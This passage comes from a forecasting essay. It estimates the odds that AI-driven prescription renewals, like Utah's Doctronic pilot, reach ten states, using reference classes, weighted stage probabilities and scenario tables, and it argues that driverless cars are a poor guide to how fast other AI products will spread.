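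The forecast allows about four years for approval. Pharmacists began prescribing contraceptives in Oregon and California in 2016, and about ten states allowed it within roughly four years. Waymo reached eight states in six years. Medical cannabis took eight years, from 1996 to 2004, to become legal in ten states. The table includes medical cannabis because states allowed it despite federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it won't intervene.

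The weighted averages are

start = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%

approval = 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 43%

rollout = 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

ten states = 0.70 × 0.43 × 0.75 ≈ 23%

Weighting the reference classes equally within each stage gives an estimate of 17%. Using only the most favourable class at each stage gives 43%, and using only the least favourable gives 5%. The choice of class matters most at the approval stage, where using driverless taxis alone would give 16% and using pharmacists alone would give 32%.

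The inside evidence is mildly encouraging. Utah went from one pilot to four in nine months, two health systems joined, and the FDA has not intervened. But the state's medical board wanted Doctronic's pilot suspended, and doctors elsewhere may lobby harder. If all this evidence is 1.5 times as likely if ten states get there as if they don't, the forecast rises from 23% to 30%.

The next table shows how some events would change the 30%, keeping the same adjustment for inside evidence.

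| Event | Change to a stage | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Utah ends review beforehand for one pilot and publishes low error rates | Start rises to 90% | 38% |
| Three more states authorize such services by the end of 2027 | Approval rises to 70% | 47% |
| A patient dies after an unreviewed renewal, and Utah suspends its pilots | Start falls to 30% | 14% |
| Companies can't get insurers or patients to pay | Rollout falls to 40% | 17% |

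The first review should come in early 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) agreed to a 12-month term with Doctronic, so the state will soon have to renew the pilot, change it or let it end. If Utah renewed the pilot but still required a doctor's approval beforehand, that would count against the forecast, because even the most willing state would have remained unconvinced after a year of data.

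### Where cars are a poor guide

Forecasts based on driverless cars greatly underestimate how quickly products that people can download will spread. OpenAI had over a billion weekly users less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, while Waymo was probably still giving fewer than a million rides a week after almost six years. Criminals can also move quickly because, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter in May 2026, an attacker doesn't have to go through an organization's slow adoption process to cause harm. Driverless cars are therefore the wrong reference class for forecasting how quickly AI fraud or hacking will spread.

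Forecasts based on the same record can also predict deployment too early, because driverless car projects had unusually patient owners. Google funded its project for more than a decade before the public could use it. Most companies would have stopped sooner, as General Motors did with Cruise.

Suppose a product loses $1 billion a year for ten years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. After ten years they are owed about $16 billion, so the product has to earn about $1.6 billion a year indefinitely. If only one such project in four succeeds, that one has to earn about $6.4 billion a year to make up for the other three. The market for driving is big enough to justify that investment, but the markets for running a small town's water treatment plant or reading a rare type of medical scan are not. If mistakes in such jobs are as dangerous as mistakes in driving, automating them could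 take longer than it did for cars, or never happen, unless a system built for a larger market can also do them.
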